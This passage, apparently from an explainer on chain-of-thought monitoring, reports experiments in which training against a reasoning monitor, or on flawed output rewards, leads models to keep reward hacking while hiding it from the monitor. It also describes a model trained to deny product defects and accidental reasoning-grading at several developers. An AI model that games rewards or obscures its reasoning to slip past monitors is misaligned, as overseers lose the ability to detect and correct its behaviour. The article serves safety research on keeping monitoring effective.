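Honest work earns the most only in the last column. A larger penalty would further lower the values in the middle row but not affect the bottom row.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google saw a similar pattern in one of its training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from the full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, including Argon.

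Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all attempts. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

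Google later hid the reasoning from the scorer and looked at a comparable run. Hacking-related wording stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. This comparison is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues. A single unplanned run also can't show how large a penalty must be to have this effect, or whether a larger model would respond similarly.

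### Training against a monitor on purpose

Planned experiments had already given reason to expect this result. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can leave the bad behaviour in place while making it harder to detect.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, modelled a coding test on that work and added two other tasks. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, and each task had a deliberate flaw:

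- In the coding task, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, while a third, hidden test checked whether the code worked in general.
- In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
- In the third task, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean. The reward required only that the result compile, so a trivial statement could pass.

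The monitor read the problem and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing this check, the monitor became less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating once it could do so without being flagged.

The example in the table suggests why this happens in two stages. At first, the policy mentions all but a few of its cheats, so the penalty mostly shifts it towards honest work. Once it finds cheats it doesn't mention, training reinforces those instead. A developer who had stopped the experiment at step 400 would have reported a success.

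The researchers made it easy for the models to discover cheats by first training the coding model on a few examples of cheating and by putting hints in the mathematics prompts. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn once it has found a cheat, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary model would find one.

A general rating of the reasoning would not have revealed the problem either, because reasoning can look complete and still omit a fact an overseer needs. The researchers had another language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for *coverage*, or how completely it explains the answer. On the mathematics task, coverage was 2.1 after training on the task reward alone and 3.3 after training against the monitor, although the monitor had become worse at detecting cheats.

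### Effects of scoring only the output

Leaving the reasoning unscored does not fully protect it. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, Anwar and colleagues found that the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the output. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other. Drori, Marks and colleagues had already warned of this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025).

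Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested flawed output rewards more directly. They trained each of three open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. One version of each model learned from a reward that matched the instructions, and the other from a reward that favoured something else. None of the rewards depended on the model's reasoning. The flawed rewards favoured exceeding the stated word limit, preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's when people had rated them equal, and writing code that passed only some of the tests.

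By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, even when the answer was up to three times too long.

These rewards contradicted the instructions, which is unusual in practice. But when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing in it contradicted the reward, their main measure of monitoring hardly changed on average (0.19, compared with 0.21). The models' reasoning tended to follow the prompt while their outputs followed the reward. This differs from a model learning to hide something to avoid a penalty, but the overseer misses the hack in both cases.

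Yan and Hewitt's remedy was to give the model a description of its actual reward:

1. Train the model once and save its attempts and their rewards.
2. Have another language model infer from these what the reward favours.
3. Train the original model again, with the inferred description in half of the prompts.
4. Update the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to mention the reward's real aim without being told.

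The monitor then flagged 85% of the hacks. The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, so this method mainly makes a bad reward visible, and the developer still has to fix it. The method also increased false alarms on some correctly trained models, especially when the task was comparing responses.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that rewarding outputs can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect depended strongly on the data. Diverse tasks and practice at following instructions were important, while training on excessively hard problems brought almost no benefit. That may help explain the decline on Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task, which used only very hard problems, although its faulty checker is a more obvious cause.

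### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Some training on reasoning may therefore be better than none, if the reward doesn't give the model a reason to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output, whether that output is good or bad. For a prompt x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

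$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

where |o_i| is the length of the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning texts for that prompt. Suppose two of four attempts cheat. If the cheating output has a probability of 0.9 after the two texts that plan the cheat and 0 after the others, the average is 0.45. The bracket is then log 2, or about 0.69. If all four texts make the output equally likely, the bracket is 0.

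An honest attempt can earn the same 0.69, so this reward gives the model no reason to conceal a cheat. The reward also needs no labels or monitor. But it depends on differences between attempts, so a policy that always gives the same cheating answer would earn zero, whatever its reasoning revealed.

In their first paper, Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task reward and the monitor's score. The policy unlearned cheating on the coding task and never began cheating on the mathematics task. On the Lean task it still cheated, but much less than before.

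Their later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), uses the reward alone to repair models whose reasoning has already become less informative. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning texts. A second term limits how far the outputs that follow a given text can differ from the original model's, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code. The paper tests this on three models, each damaged in a different way.

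The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to write shorter reasoning. On a set of science questions, a language-model judge's rating of the reasoning, based on coverage and readability, had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss, or less than 0.2 points, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. However, the rating relies on coverage, which had risen under monitor pressure in the earlier experiment even as cheating became harder to detect.

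The other two models give stronger evidence, because the researchers could check the monitor against actual misbehaviour. One was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor. The other was a customer-service version of GPT-OSS-120B. It had learned from invented documents to deny product defects, and from other documents about a monitor and the threat of being shut down. The last column is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

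| Model | Misbehaves | Monitor detects | Misbehaves undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer service, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

Undetected misbehaviour fell greatly in both models, but in the coding model mainly because it cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of its remaining cheats. Further tests showed that the damaged model would also have written correct code from most of the repaired model's reasoning. The reward had moved the model towards honest behaviour it was already capable of, which might not happen with a model that is not already capable of behaving honestly.

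Removing the limit on drift reduced the coding model's cheating further, to 10.7%, but it also reduced the share of fully correct programs from 48.6% to 20.7%. Without the limit, then, more than two-thirds of the programs must have failed even the visible tests.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety tests, monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether a 7-billion-parameter model would give an unsafe response. On one test, a small monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The reasoning sometimes became much longer, which makes a model more expensive to run.

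This reward can be gamed too, for example by copying the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B during training that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. When told this, the model wrote the answer at least twice in 55% of its reasoning texts, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. The measured informativeness rose by about a quarter, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference, and a judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of texts.

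### What developers say they do

Google and OpenAI both have policies against scoring reasoning directly, at least in their most important models. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker say OpenAI remains committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. These policies follow the advice in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

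Developers have still scored reasoning by mistake. Anthropic reported that a technical error during Claude Mythos's training had exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a separate, smaller one had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the smaller error.

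OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded reasoning during training, but concluded that this probably didn't substantially affect monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. This is consistent with Google's result, because Google specifically penalized shortcuts, whereas reasoning that is incidentally included when a grader scores something else may barely affect the score.

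Outsiders have few ways to check how well these policies work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four. OpenAI has begun reporting how well its models can control their own reasoning, as an early warning that they may be able to hide it.

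OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase this control. It also found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text. OpenAI expects both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor. The trends would also make the last column of the first table less realistic, because a model that can work out a cheat without writing it down loses little by leaving it out of its reasoning.
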